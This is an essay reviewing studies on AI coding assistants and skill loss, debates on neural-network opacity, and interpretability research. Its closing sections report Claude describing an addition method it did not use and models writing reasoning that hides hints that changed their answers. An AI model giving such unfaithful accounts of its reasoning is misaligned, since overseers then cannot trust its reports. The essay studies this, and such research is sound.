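In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how using an AI coding assistant affects learning. They ran the randomised trial for Anthropic, which sells such an assistant. They asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to write two features with Trio, a Python library none of them knew. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished the coding about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be chance.

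Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people had used the assistant. Anthropic reported these averages:

| What people did | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked about ideas and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
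| Asked one or two questions, then had the AI write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on the AI to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

These results are only weak evidence that asking questions protects people's understanding. The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable engineers may have asked more questions. The engineers also took the quiz straight after the task, so it did not measure whether the gap would last.

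Programmers may not understand their own programs, which is a different problem from not knowing a new library. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested how well 54 computer science students understood a game they had built, similar to noughts and crosses. One group used an AI agent that edited their code directly. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so the students had to write most of the code themselves. The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but did much worse on questions about the code they had just submitted.

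All the students then had to add features without the agent, and the two groups did about equally well. The agent's users seem to have started with better code but understood it less. When they used the agent, students with weak web-programming skills produced first versions as accurate as those of stronger students, but understood them less well. A working program used to be fair evidence that its author understood something about programming, but it is now much weaker evidence.

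The loss was smaller in an experiment reported in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026). Each of the 35 participants wrote one short piece of code alone and another with an AI chatbot. The experimenters planted errors in both, and in a third piece that the participant had never seen. Participants found 88.5% of the errors in the code they had written alone, 80% in the code they had written with AI and 66.9% in the unfamiliar code. They also searched the code they had written alone fastest.

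Using AI saved participants about ten minutes of programming on average, and checking the result took them only half a minute longer. That seems worthwhile for such a small task. But one participant described the temptation to leave problems for later: "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self." The extra time could be much greater in a large program that people must maintain for years, which the experiment did not test.

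Both experiments used AI models from early 2025. Newer agents can often finish a day's work by themselves, so their users may be even less involved in writing the code.

Surveys suggest that professionals often accept code they do not understand. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh. It found that 93.1% agreed AI had solved a problem for them in a way they could not afterwards explain, and 99.1% had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Both figures include anyone to whom this had happened even once. Most programmers have probably also accepted a colleague's code with a bug in it, but the survey gives no figure for that to compare. The study, which also observed 14 developers at work, found that people understood code better if they had written it or if it followed their team's usual conventions,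 and that seniority made less difference.

Other studies have found smaller effects or none. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who had practised with an early AI tool did about as well without it as those who had never used it, even a week later. Oertel and colleagues mention a study of 21 people that found no major difference in comprehension. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. For most of them, a pattern of practice that the paper links to AI use was associated with slower improvement, but this was not the case for those connected to elite competition teams. The best programmers may use AI to practise more effectively, or they might have improved anyway.

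Long-term effects are especially uncertain. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that the largest records of AI use, with millions of observations, do not measure what people learned, while the experiments that measure learning have at most about a thousand participants.

The programmers in these studies do not seem to have much of an illusion about their understanding. The students in Balepur's study knew they understood the agent's code less well, and they still preferred the agent. Of the 33 people who rated their understanding in Oertel and colleagues' study, 12 gave their own code a higher rating and 18 rated both pieces the same. Higher ratings went with finding errors faster. People are often surprised to find that they cannot explain a zipper, but many of these programmers had knowingly given up some understanding to save time.

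Programmers already relied on code that other people wrote, as left-pad showed, but left-pad's author understood it. If nobody has read an AI-written program, there may never have been anyone who understood it. People can still read it afterwards. In Oertel's experiment, where the unfamiliar code was mostly AI-written, participants found two-thirds of its errors in about four minutes, though each piece was only a short function.

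## Arguments about whether neural networks are a different case

People can read the instructions in an ordinary program, even if nobody has, but a trained neural network consists mostly of numbers, called weights, that have no names or comments. Some people who build networks conclude that technology has never produced anything like them. Others reply that networks only make an old problem easier to see. Much of the argument has taken place on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. People there sometimes misunderstand each other because "the AI" can mean either the program that trains a network or the resulting weights.

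### Training code and weights

The program that trains a neural network can be short. In nanoGPT, an open-source program by Andrej Karpathy, about 300 lines of code define a language model and about 300 more train it. A competent programmer can explain what each line does. The largest models need far more code, mainly to coordinate thousands of processors, but engineers can read that code too.

Training a neural network produces a file of weights. The smallest version of GPT-2, which nanoGPT can reproduce, has 124 million of them, and GPT-3 has 175 billion. Reading one weight a second for eight hours a day would take about 12 years for the first file and more than 16,000 for the second. Reading the Linux kernel on the same schedule, at one line a second, would take nearly four years, so size is only part of the difference. Someone usually wrote each line of Linux for a reason, whereas a weight's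 value comes from many small adjustments that reduced the network's errors.

Thane Ruthenis makes the same distinction in *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*. Researchers know how networks are laid out and trained, but not which algorithms a trained model runs when it answers a question. Ruthenis also suspects that most people think a programmer wrote each of a chatbot's abilities. That belief would be a real illusion, but the only evidence for it is conversations and online comments, and several commenters replied that most users have no such definite idea of what software is.

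Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that engineers don't necessarily know exactly what a neural network does just because every step is simple arithmetic. They make this case in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their example is a car's differential, which lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds on a bend. The laws of physics govern every atom in it, but someone who asks how it works wants an explanation of the gears. Researchers can follow all of a network's arithmetic and still lack this kind of explanation.

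Few experts dispute that the inner workings of neural networks are still poorly understood. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president that recent advances had "resolved" this black-box problem, and it later told the UK Parliament the same. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the claim was false. One of the firm's partners later admitted that the claim was false.

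### How new the problem is

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the lack of understanding of how neural networks work "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". A food-delivery app lets customers tip the driver because somebody programmed it to, but when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another or why it sometimes makes a mistake. Amodei repeats the researcher Chris Olah's saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) makes a similar comparison, to a gardener who has watered and weeded a tomato plant but cannot explain how the plant works.

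Yudkowsky and Soares call their chapter on the subject "Grown, Not Crafted". Their example of a crafted system is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. They write that its engineers could have said what every number in the program meant and roughly how changing it would affect play.

These contrasts are slightly overstated. Deep Blue's engineers knew what its numbers meant but could not predict its moves. If they could have, they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. Similarly, nobody programmed Amazon's directory entry to go blank in October 2025. But Amazon's engineers could trace that fault to a single out-of-date check, while nobody can routinely trace a chatbot's wrong sentence to its cause in the same way. This describes the difference better than Amodei does.

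Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, used much the same test in a comment on Ruthenis's post. He put bridges, planes and the Linux kernel in one category, because engineers can usually answer questions about why they behave as they do. He put trained networks in another, with most medicines and the crop varieties that farmers have bred. By that test, trained networks have plenty of precedents. Farmers, for example, improved wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. Amodei comes close to conceding that there are precedents in a footnote, which lists economies, snowflakes and the development of the human brain as things people understand in principle but not in detail.

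"Unprecedented" is therefore wrong for technology as a whole, though it is more defensible for machines and software. According to AI Frontiers' summary of the book, the field began by looking for the principles behind intelligence, much as aeronautical engineers study wing shapes, and turned to growing systems when progress was slow. LeCun would presumably say that the theory will follow, as it did for the steam engine. That depends partly on why things that people grow are so much harder to understand than things they build.

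### Design with a story attached

Alex Flint gave a detailed answer in *Search versus design* (2020). He describes design as a loop that alternates between *construction*, in which engineers put materials together until something works, and *factorization*, in which they rearrange the result into parts they can describe briefly. For example, a programmer might write one long block of code, then move the lines that keep checking whether a server has finished its job into a separate function, with a note describing what the function does. After that, the programmer only needs to remember the note.

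Flint builds up a definition of what makes such a thing understandable:

- A *helpful story* about an artifact is both simple and accurate. It is simple if people find it easy to grasp, and accurate if treating the artifact as though the story were the whole truth leads to no harm or surprise.
- An *abstraction layer* is an artifact together with a helpful story about it.
- A *comprehensible artifact* is an abstraction layer made from parts that are themselves comprehensible artifacts, with only a limited amount of extra work joining them together.

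A car meets the last definition. The driver has a simple and accurate explanation of the pedals and the wheel, the mechanic has one of the engine, and there are others for the engine's parts. A tree does not meet it, although biologists have studied trees for centuries. A neural network that tells cats from dogs falls in between. It is simple for its users, since another programmer only needs to know that it takes a picture and returns a label with a probability. But nobody has comparable explanations of its internal workings, so its makers are in almost the same position as its users.

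Flint describes search as construction and evaluation without factorization. Most programs that a computer could run are too tangled for anyone to follow, and the same is presumably true of networks. A process that rewards only performance doesn't favor the rare readable ones. Even if training began with a readable network, each adjustment would probably make it less readable.

The argument is persuasive about networks but too broad as a claim about search. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose work Flint discusses, uses search to find short lists of rules, such as one that predicts another arrest for anyone with more than three previous offences. Every candidate is a short list of rules, so the one the search selects is readable. Search produces unreadable results when most of the candidates are unreadable and the score ignores readability. Rudin argues that many models will fit a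 limited set of data about equally well, and that at least one of them is likely to be readable. However, nobody has found a short list of rules that can hold a conversation.

Adding an explanation afterwards is harder. Flint describes a study in which Mike Wu and colleagues trained networks for medical diagnosis so that a decision tree, a simple chart of yes-or-no questions, would give similar answers. On one task, the tree and the network agreed in about 85 to 90% of test cases. The tree cannot explain the remaining cases, in which the network gave the opposite answer. Even where they agree, the tree may not show how the network reached its answer.

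### Sorting a list of numbers

Flint's main example is a program that must sort whole numbers without ever failing, because a single mistake would kill people. Flint would not trust a neural network trained to do this even if it passed every test, because the tests can only cover lists up to some length and numbers up to some size.

There are too many possible lists to test them all, even if the lists are short. There are 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, possible lists of ten numbers between 0 and 99. A computer that tested a billion lists a second would need more than 3,000 years.

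An ordinary sorting program does not need all those tests. One simple method takes the numbers one at a time and inserts each into its proper place among those already in order. If the first five are in order, all six are in order after the sixth goes in, and the same reasoning applies to every later number, so the argument covers every possible list. To make a similar argument about the network, Flint would have to take it apart, work out what each piece does, and write the method down.

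The explanation that comes with a written program can also be false. Tim Peters devised TimSort, a sorting method, for the Python language in 2002, and it later became part of Java and Android. Its safety depended on a rule about the lengths of the stretches it had already sorted. In 2015, Stijn de Gouw and colleagues tried to prove that the program followed this rule and found that it did not, so certain very long lists could crash the Java version. Thirteen years of use had not revealed the mistake. But because the rule was stated, people could check whether the program followed it and then repair the program.

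In the discussion under Flint's essay, one commenter objected that nobody should build a system in which one sorting error kills people. The commenter would trust the network more than a person after it passed several million tests on the same kind of lists. Flint admitted that the example was unrealistic, but held that advanced systems will have some properties that must never fail. Another commenter pointed out that a formal proof can make people certain of a program they do not understand. The 1.6 million lines of proof for the xv6 kernel are now a large-scale example. However, that proof needed an exact statement of what the kernel should do, and there is no such statement for "give a helpful answer" as there is for sorting.

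### Whether the story does any work

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that the important question is why an artifact works. A designed object works because its makers reasoned from a story about how it would work, while an object found by search works because it passed the evaluation. Christiano added that most real things work for both reasons, and that similarity to things that worked before is a third. Rocketdyne's engineers had reasons for changing their injectors but relied on 2,000 tests to choose among the designs. Regulators trust a new jetliner largely because it resembles the last one.

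Flint answered that a manual plays no part in making an air conditioner run and only has to be true. But Christiano's distinction shows a problem with Flint's hope that computers could produce artifacts and stories together. A search that selects stories people find convincing may select false ones. Flint agreed that a search could not distinguish faithful stories from unfaithful ones.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, disputed the claim that search does not benefit from separate parts. Living things are highly modular, although evolution did not plan them, and modular things are easier to improve because a change to one part does not affect the others. Ngo therefore expects networks to develop modules as well. This is close to Simon's argument that complex things tend to have stable parts. Flint accepted that networks are somewhat modular but thought this was not enough to make them easy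 to understand, since trees also have modules and biologists still have to work out what each one does. The two views are compatible, since researchers may be able to take networks apart even if the work is slow.

Flint also tested his account of design on himself. He wrote a small program over about five hours and stopped every ten minutes to note what he was doing. The work felt more like following familiar recipes than searching. At one point he got an error code that normally means the user lacks permission, so he spent time changing how his program logged in. The actual problem was that the project he had asked about did not exist yet. One programmer's notes are weak evidence, and Christiano suspected that people search through ideas without being aware of it.

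Flint's claim that people had automated search but not design is no longer quite true. AI agents, which are themselves products of search, now write programs that engineers can understand, with named functions and explanatory notes. This doesn't make the networks themselves any easier to understand.

### Understanding a kernel in pieces

Like a neural network, the Linux kernel is probably too big for any one person to understand. It differs in that its programmers can divide it up, and each can rely on short descriptions of the parts that others look after.

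Dividing the work of understanding a technology among many people helps only after someone has identified its parts, so a thousand researchers could not understand a language model this way. They could each take a layer, but nobody has a list of what the layers do, and one ability may depend on weights in many of them.

People lose track of how a neural network works when an automatic process chooses its weights and there are too many to study one by one. Using artificial neurons does not by itself cause this, since a person can build a small network by hand, choosing each weight for a reason, and then explain it as easily as any other small program.

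### Taking the labels off

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, thinks people overrate the alternatives to neural networks. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) starts from a textbook diagram of cause and effect. The season affects rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery. The diagram looks easy to understand, but the mathematics doesn't use its labels. The same equations could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work.

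Wentworth replaces the words in the diagram with random strings of letters, so that working out what each variable stands for becomes the same kind of task as working out what a neuron responds to. A label may also be wrong, and it can stop people from checking whether, for example, a variable called "tree" reliably tracks trees. Wentworth sees an advantage in networks, because nobody can mistake an unlabelled number for one they understand.

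The puzzle is not very hard, though. Five names can be matched to five variables in 120 ways, but only the season has no cause, only the wet pavement has two, and only slipperiness affects nothing else. Rain and the sprinkler occupy matching positions, so two possibilities remain. Rainfall records would probably be enough to tell them apart.

Byrnes made a more general version of this objection in a review of Wentworth's post. A method that solves a problem with five unlabelled numbers is easier to interpret than one that needs 5,000, but if the figures are a trillion and a quadrillion, neither method is readable and the difference hardly matters. Byrnes therefore thought the post's title was too strong and suggested saying that systems based on logic or probability "can be giant inscrutable messes too".

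That weaker claim seems right, but it leaves out where the labels come from. In the textbook diagram, somebody decided that a variable would stand for rain and would supply it with measurements of rain, and the label records that decision. Removing the label destroys information that people once had, much as losing the records for Fogbank did. A trained network's inner variables never had such labels. Wentworth shows only that a designed system can end up in the same condition as a network by losing its labels.

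### Where the complexity comes from

In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argues that the complexity of language models comes from their subject matter rather than from their being neural networks. The title adapts Yudkowsky's phrase for the large grids of numbers inside a model. 1a3orn questions whether any other kind of system that predicted human writing as well as GPT-4 would be simpler. People write about nearly everything, real or imagined, so a good predictor has to store a great deal about the world in some form. 1a3orn adds that digital networks are the easiest brain-like systems to study, because researchers can read every number exactly and follow the calculation in order, whereas brain cells fire at irregular times and are hard to measure.

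Byrnes turns this into a dilemma in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?* (2025), which asks whether a fact such as "tires are usually black" would appear in the code that programmers write for an advanced AI. If so, they would have to write down an enormous number of facts with all their exceptions, such as tires of other colours and muddy ones that no longer look black. Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in 1984, tried to record common sense by hand and never came close to what language models can do. If the fact is not in the code, the code must describe a way of learning it. That code could be short and clear, but so was the code that trained GPT-3, a model Yudkowsky calls inscrutable.

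The dilemma counts against the hope for a short, readable program that already contains knowledge of the world. It counts less against the hope for a long program whose contents are easy to find and correct, because the world's complexity explains why a model must be big but not why its contents must be so hard to find. An encyclopaedia is also very long, but a reader can look up tires, find the sentence about their colour and correct it. A learning program might likewise store each fact in a known format and place.

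1a3orn is more hopeful about understanding a network's weights, and compares them to Tycho Brahe's vast tables of observations. An astronomer in 1600 might have despaired of the tables, yet Johannes Kepler found the laws of planetary motion in them. This analogy is in tension with the rest of the post. A few short laws lay behind Brahe's tables, but if networks are complicated because the world is, there may be no equally short law behind their weights. Researchers could still find simple rules for how a network stores what it knows, even if it knows too much for anyone to list. Experiments can test whether they have begun to do so, and have already identified some meaningful parts of networks.

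### Legg's theorem

Cole Wyeth, an AI researcher, argues that even a simple and elegant learning program would end up complicated. One of his reasons, in *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), is a theorem by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg considers endless sequences of 0s and 1s that a computer program can generate. A predictor reads the sequence so far and guesses the next symbol. It has learned the sequence if, after some point, it makes no more mistakes. The complexity K of a sequence or a predictor is the length of the shortest program for it.

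The theorem says that if a predictor p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, then

K(p) > n − c,

where c is a fixed number that does not depend on p or n. A predictor that can learn everything up to a high level of complexity must itself be about that complex.

The proof is short:

1. Take any predictor and ask for its first guess. Write down the opposite symbol.
2. Show the predictor that symbol, ask for its next guess, and again write down the opposite. Continue for ever.
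3. The predictor gets every symbol of this sequence wrong, so it never learns it.
4. A program that generates the sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor.

Legg showed that every predictor fails on some sequence about as complex as itself, so only a complex predictor can succeed on every sequence up to a high level of complexity. This holds even with unlimited data and computing time.

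The theorem proves less about neural networks than it may seem to, because it covers the worst case, and people do not write in order to defeat a particular predictor. Simple predictors can also learn some very complex sequences. For example, a program that always guesses 0 can learn any sequence that eventually becomes all 0s, however complex its beginning.

The theorem also concerns the predictor's own program, not what it stores after seeing data. Applied to the few hundred lines of nanoGPT, it implies that there are some sequences the code cannot learn to predict, but not what the weights will look like. Wyeth applies the theorem to the weights by treating the trained model as a new predictor, which keeps learning from the text a user gives it. The theorem would then require the model to be complex only if the model could learn every sequence up to a high complexity, and nobody has shown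 that any model can.

Besides, something long can still be easy to understand. A telephone directory has high complexity in Legg's sense, because no short rule generates the numbers, but anyone can use it. The theorem applies equally to programs written by people and programs found by search. It supports 1a3orn's view that powerful predictors will be big, but it does not show whether they must be unreadable.

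Wyeth also argues from compression. If a file contains a pattern, the file can be made shorter, so a perfectly compressed file looks like random noise. Someone who inspected a learner that had compressed its knowledge as much as possible would therefore see no patterns. But real networks are not perfectly compressed, since developers often store the weights less precisely with little loss of quality. Wyeth calls the essay "intuitive speculation", which seems fair.

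### Watching a network learn

Readable training code does not guarantee that anyone understands the training. Stein and Raidl compare training to complex processes in nature and give three reasons why researchers find it hard to follow.

The result can depend heavily on the random weights a network starts with. A ball balanced on the ridge of a roof may roll down either side after the slightest nudge, and a small change in the starting weights can similarly lead to a quite different network. Training also involves feedback. In its basic form, each step replaces the weights w with

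w − η∇L(w),

where L is the loss, ∇L(w) shows how the loss changes with each weight, and η sets the size of the step. The correction depends on the current weights, which are the result of all the earlier corrections. The third reason is that the outcome depends on the training data, much as an animal's behaviour depends on its surroundings.

Stein and Raidl point to several effects that surprised researchers who could record every step. In "grokking", for example, a network that has long mastered its training examples suddenly starts to do well on new ones. They think some of this opacity may be irreducible, because networks could not learn as they do without the properties that cause it.

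This argument needs a further step, because sensitivity to small changes limits only exact prediction, which is one part of understanding. People understand the ball on the roof even though they cannot say which way it will fall. Meteorologists cannot forecast the weather on a given day next year, but they can explain storms. Researchers might one day explain grokking without being able to predict a single weight.

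In a comment on Ruthenis's post, 1a3orn used a similar comparison to argue against alarm. Engineers cannot redirect the swirling gas in a rocket's exhaust, but they can redesign the rocket. Similarly, developers find it hard to edit a finished model but can change what goes into its training, and a model that plays chess well will have seen a lot of chess. This control is useful, much like farmers' control over which plants they breed, but it is coarse. Developers who know that a model has read many chess games cannot tell from that which positions it will misjudge.

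### Reliability without an explanation

People may not need an explanation if they have good evidence that a thing works. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors have long followed this principle. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium steadies people's moods.

Plausible explanations have also done harm. For years surgeons removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer, because a theory of how the disease spread, which trials eventually showed to be false, implied that this would help. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, although researchers usually have a reason to expect them to work. London concludes that medical AI needs careful testing more than explanations, and that always preferring a simpler but less accurate model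 could lead to deaths.

London's hardest case is a network that predicted which patients with pneumonia would die. It rated people with asthma as being at lower risk than average. They did die less often, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the scores to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma could have died. London replies that the network correctly predicted who dies under normal treatment, and that the mistake would be using it for another purpose.

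That is true, but somebody had to notice the problem. Rich Caruana and his colleagues found it because a readable set of rules, learned from the same kind of data, included one that asthma lowered the risk. The pattern would have counted as a success in tests of accuracy on past patients. An explanation can reveal a danger that nobody thought to test for. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a strong case against unexplained systems that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

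In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, Joshua Kroll (2018) goes further than London and denies that any system is "wholly inscrutable". Kroll argues that people can always understand software through what its makers built it to do and through its inputs and outputs. An advertising company may not know why someone saw a particular advertisement, but it knows that the system makes money, and it could have designed the system to keep better records. If a lender finds that its model favours well-dressed applicants, it should reject the model even though such applicants do tend to have higher incomes, because good clothes do not make anyone repay a loan. Kroll thinks companies that call their systems inscrutable are often avoiding responsibility for a choice they made.

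This is a good argument about responsibility, but it does not settle whether anyone understands the weights. Kroll concedes that learned mechanisms are generally difficult to understand. The word "wholly" also makes the claim too easy to satisfy, because somebody always knows roughly what a system is for. No system is opaque by Kroll's standard, though nearly all were by Humphreys's. One reply to the statement that nobody understands large AI models, published in Communications of the ACM, is to ask what "actually" understanding one would mean. Much of the disagreement comes from leaving that question open.

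London and Kroll both assume that a system has a definite purpose. London wants regulators to limit each medical system to the tasks on which it has passed tests, just as they approve a drug for particular illnesses. That could work well for a network that examines photographs of the retina, but a general-purpose chatbot has no fixed list of tasks, and its users keep inventing new uses for it. Aspirin also stayed the same for a century while doctors learned what it did to people. Developers replace a chatbot's model much sooner, so much of what people learned from using the old model may not apply to the new one.

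## What researchers find inside trained networks

Researchers who want to know how a trained network produces its answers have to study its weights and its *activations*, the numbers its neurons output for a particular input. This work, called mechanistic interpretability, has produced detailed accounts of some very small networks and partial accounts of a few large ones. Several of those accounts later needed correcting.

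### A network that adds in circles

The best-known success concerns addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where 10 + 3 is 1 because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add this way with the numbers from 0 to 112, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. The network received the numbers only as 113 different symbols. It saw the answers to 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and soon got those right but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to get nearly all the others right too. This delayed improvement, called "grokking", had surprised earlier researchers.

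Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how the network adds two numbers a and b:

1. It turns each number into an angle. For a whole number k, called a frequency, a becomes the angle 2πka/113, which the network stores as a cosine and a sine. Going all the way round the circle leads back to the same angle, so the wrapping takes care of itself.
2. It combines these to get the cosine and sine for a + b, using rules from school trigonometry such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
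3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). This reaches its highest value, 1, when c is correct.
4. It does this for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds up the results and picks the c with the highest total.

One frequency would hardly be enough. With k = 14, the right answer scores 1, but an answer that is 8 too high or too low scores 0.998, so a little noise could put a wrong answer ahead. The other frequencies rule out most wrong answers that score this close. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no other answer scores more than 2.6.

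The researchers tested this account by interfering with the network. Of the 512 neurons in its main layer, 433 each closely followed a formula that used a single frequency, and replacing their outputs with the formulas' values did not change the network's accuracy. Removing any of the five frequencies from the final scores made the network much worse, while removing everything else cut its already tiny error by 70%.

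Knowing the frequencies also let Nanda and colleagues watch the method develop. It grew gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the network was still doing badly on new pairs. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as training removed what the network had memorised. This explains much of an example Stein and Raidl give of opaque learning, although Nanda and colleagues still could not predict when the improvement would come. They also did much of the analysis by hand, and their measures of progress apply only to this task.

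### Two revisions

Five months later, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks trained on 59 numbers could add in another way. They called the first method the clock and the new one the pizza, because the pizza uses the inside of the circle as well as the edge.

The pizza method also works on an ordinary clock face. The point halfway between 10 and 3 lies towards 12:30, and the point halfway between 5 and 8 lies in the opposite direction, towards 6:30. On a clock, both pairs add up to 1, and the midpoint of every other pair with that sum falls on the same line through the centre. A network can therefore find the answer from the line the midpoint is on. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. The network that Zhong and colleagues examined avoided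 this problem by using several circles with different frequencies. It got 32.8% of answers right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

Zhong and colleagues thought that the method a network learned depended on its design, and that networks with ordinary *attention*, a mechanism that lets a network adjust how much each input counts, tended to use the clock. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) disagree in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They studied all the neurons that shared a frequency as a single group. They found nearly identical patterns in the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of the two methods, and both patterns looked like the pizza. They concluded that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in such networks.

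*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds a single method behind both. It compares the method to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a rule for identifying a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. The networks can follow the rule only approximately, because 59 and 113 are prime and do not divide into smaller cycles.

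All these papers agree about the circles and the frequencies, but not about how the network combines its two inputs, which is a large part of explaining how it adds. Researchers can test such a network on every possible input, yet they were still correcting the first account nearly three years after it appeared.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Nobody has a comparably full account of any large language model. The most detailed attempt so far on a commercial one may be *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024.

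Single neurons in such models usually respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore built a *replacement model*, which imitates the original model's neurons with 30 million "features", each meant to respond to one recognisable thing. For a given prompt, they can graph which features influenced which others, then test the graph by suppressing or swapping features in the original model. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for instance, the graph included features for Texas. Swapping in features for California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento.

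For 36 + 59, the graph contained two parallel paths that together gave 95. One was approximate, and added something near 36 to something near 60 to get a total near 92. The other dealt only with the last digits, and worked like a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5.

The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. Claude described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. But when the researchers traced the answer in this conversation, they found the same two paths as before.

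The reply describes a correct way to add, but not the way the model did it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, and learned to add separately, as training adjusted its weights to reduce its errors. People overrate their own explanations too, but someone who says "I carried the 1" usually did. The microwave oven's panel shows its owner nothing about the magnetron, whereas Claude gives a simple, believable explanation of its own workings that is wrong. This is harmless for 36 + 59, but it could do harm if someone relied on such an explanation to decide whether to trust a harder calculation.

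The feature for 6 and 9 also turned up in unexpected places, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which suggests that the feature is involved in addition.

Lindsey and colleagues describe serious limits to the method. By their own judgment, it gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. Even in those, they saw only a small part of what the model was doing. The replacement model doesn't reproduce the original exactly, and it leaves out how the original's attention is determined. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) adds that understanding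 one graph took a person a few hours, even for a prompt of tens of words.

### What models leave out of their reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, and reading it is much easier than tracing features. But Lindsey's team also found Claude inventing steps. When they gave it a hard problem and a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint and wrote reasoning that led to the suggested answer.

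A 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions a hint that changed its answer. They asked a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25% of these cases and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young also ran a larger version of the test on 12 models whose weights are public.

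Young asked 498 questions and collected 10,276 cases in which a hint towards a wrong answer had changed a model's choice. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and bigger models were not consistently better. The kind of hint mattered a good deal, but so did the way of counting:

| Hint | Acknowledged, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by keywords and three other AI judges |
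|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key is attached to the question | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The keyword search counted any mention of the professor as an acknowledgment, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. It is debatable whether a model is being faithful if it mentions the professor, writes a page of its own reasoning and then chooses the professor's answer anyway. For DeepSeek-R1, Young's main figure was 74.8%, nearly double what Chen's team had found. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for what counts as an acknowledgment.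 A percentage from one of these studies is therefore hard to interpret without the details of the test.

The test can also make models look worse than they are. It counts an answer as influenced by the hint whenever the model switches to the hinted answer, but a model that is unsure between two answers may switch for some other reason, and then it would have no influence from the hint to acknowledge.

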